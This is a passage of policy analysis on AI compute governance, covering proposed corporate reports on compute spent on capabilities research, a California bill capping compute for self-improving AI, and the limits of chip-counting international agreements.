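Capabilities R&D includes running experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, and training stronger models. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. Companies also use models internally, for instance to write code or to produce attempts for reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen count this inference as capabilities R&D when it contributes to stronger models. They acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define precisely.

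In each report, the company would also explain how it made the estimate, give an error rate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as having little effect on capabilities. Outside auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the reports in their SB 53 frameworks, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with legal liability.

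Such reports would improve estimates of concentration because a company with more total compute may use less for research than a smaller rival. In Dean and Larsen's second example, a company that deliberately slows its research puts 20 percent of its compute into capabilities work and 51 percent into serving customers. If OpenAI had done this with its 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would have used about 350,000 for capabilities. In the first example, the capabilities share is 66 percent, including customer use that feeds into training. At that share, Meta's laboratory would have used 660,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents for capabilities, more than OpenAI, even though outsiders who saw only the totals would have put OpenAI far ahead.

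If developers published only the percentage of their compute that they use for R&D, outsiders would need estimates of total compute to calculate each developer's share of the leaders' R&D compute. Those estimates are very uncertain for Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers could remove that uncertainty by also publishing their total chip-hours, provided that they all converted different chips in the same way. Google would also need to specify which of its compute counts as DeepMind's.

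With both totals and percentages, researchers could calculate an HHI for R&D compute several times a year instead of working from annual estimates. They could also see whether a developer that buys many more chips is using them for research or to serve customers. The reports would still not show who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, because the category for capabilities R&D combines final runs with experiments. A law with a threshold for individual models would need separate figures for final runs. Any concentration measure would remain incomplete unless the Chinese developers reported too.

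Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. It would also limit the share of a company's compute it could devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and a state office would review that limit every quarter.

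Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. The rule for choosing them will matter because the five American developers with the most compute are not necessarily the five with the best models or the fastest research.

### Agreements that count chips

Some proposals for international agreements would have governments register and inspect large clusters of AI chips. This approach relies on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes a cluster large enough to be counted. If frontier training comes to need less compute, smaller clusters will become relevant. An agreement with a fixed size threshold would then cover less of the relevant activity each year. If governments lowered the threshold, they would have to inspect more sites, including many that do ordinary work.

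The negotiators would need to decide in advance how the limit should fall, and they would need reliable data on algorithmic efficiency. The rate at which efficiency improves is very uncertain. If it improves sixfold a year, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 36 in two years to keep covering the same capability, but if it doubles every 16 months, the limit would have to fall by less than a factor of three.

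Counting chips remains useful for an agreement that mainly aims to slow the leaders, because their total stock of chips would be hard to overlook and gives some indication of how fast they can advance. Chip counts are much weaker support for a promise that nobody anywhere will train a model above a certain level of capability. To support that promise, governments would also have to test models and share what they learn about new training methods, and they would probably have to renegotiate the agreement as those methods improved.
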